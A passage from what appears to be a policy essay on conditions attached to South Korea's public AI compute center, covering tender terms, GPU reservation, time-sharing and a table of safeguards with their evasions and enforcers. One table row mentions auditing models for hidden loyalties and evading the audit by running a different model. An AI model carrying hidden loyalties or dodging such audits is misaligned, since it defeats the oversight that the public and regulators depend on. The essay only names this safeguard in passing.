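The two failed tenders are the best evidence that conditions can be too demanding. Private partners would have paid for much of the Center and carried most of the risk without controlling it. But the government relaxed several terms at once, so nobody knows which one had kept bidders away. At the groundbreaking in August 2026, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said that earlier worries about low profits had completely reversed, so bidders would probably accept stricter terms now, but the government has already signed the contract.

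In the government's second GPU purchase, in June 2026, however, the hosts kept 34 percent of the GPUs for themselves, up from 20 percent in the first, according to Kim. The government reserved all 2,016 of the newest chips for public use, so the exchange may be fairer than it looks from the percentages, but the ministry has not published the calculation behind it.

Delay is a more serious objection, because chips lose value while officials argue over conditions. The Center is due to open in 2028, three years after the first tender. But publishing scores, naming the licence and setting an end date add little delay, since they require only a few paragraphs in a contract. Separation and divided control take much longer, so a government could save them for the largest projects.

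The objection about scale is that a reservation breaks up a cluster whose value depends on its size. A training run that takes 70 days on 10,000 GPUs would take about 100 days on 7,000, if speed fell in proportion. The government could instead reserve time, giving the main developer the whole cluster for 255 days a year and small users the whole cluster for the other 110. Small users who run a service every day can't wait for their turn, so they would need a few hundred GPUs permanently, but this would break up the cluster much less than permanently reserving 3,000.

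A condition is only useful if somebody can enforce it. Any capable government, including China's and those of the Gulf states, can enforce conditions on companies when it wants to. Enforcing conditions on the government itself takes courts, a parliament or auditors that it doesn't control. South Korea, Japan, India, the United States and the EU's members have these to varying degrees, and are the "democracies" in the table below.

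| Safeguard | Step it interrupts | Main way to evade it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores, blind trials | Selection | Criteria written for one applicant | Democracies, where losers can go to court |
| Reserved capacity | Exclusion of rivals | Idle time returns to the host | Democracies, Singapore; China and the Gulf if rulers wish |
| Equal terms of access | Exclusion of rivals | Slow service at the same price | Democracies; China against private firms |
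| Separate cloud operator | Exclusion of rivals | Separate company, same owner | EU most easily, since public centres already host; other democracies with new rules |
| Release of weights | Exclusion of rivals | Old model or narrow licence | Any government that funds a model |
| Withdrawal for poor use | Finance | Pointless calculations | Any government that owns the chips |
| Expiry dates | Finance, political influence | Automatic renewal | Democracies; the United States over Gulf chip licences |
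| Public equity or revenue share | Finance, corporate control | Overpriced deals with affiliates | South Korea and Japan, with strict audits |
| Logs of large compute use | State direction | Work split among hosts | Democracies, if the log-keeper is independent |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | State direction, political influence | A different model in use | Democracies with skilled independent auditors |
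| Divided control | State direction | One leader appoints every body | Democracies; not China or the Gulf monarchies at present |
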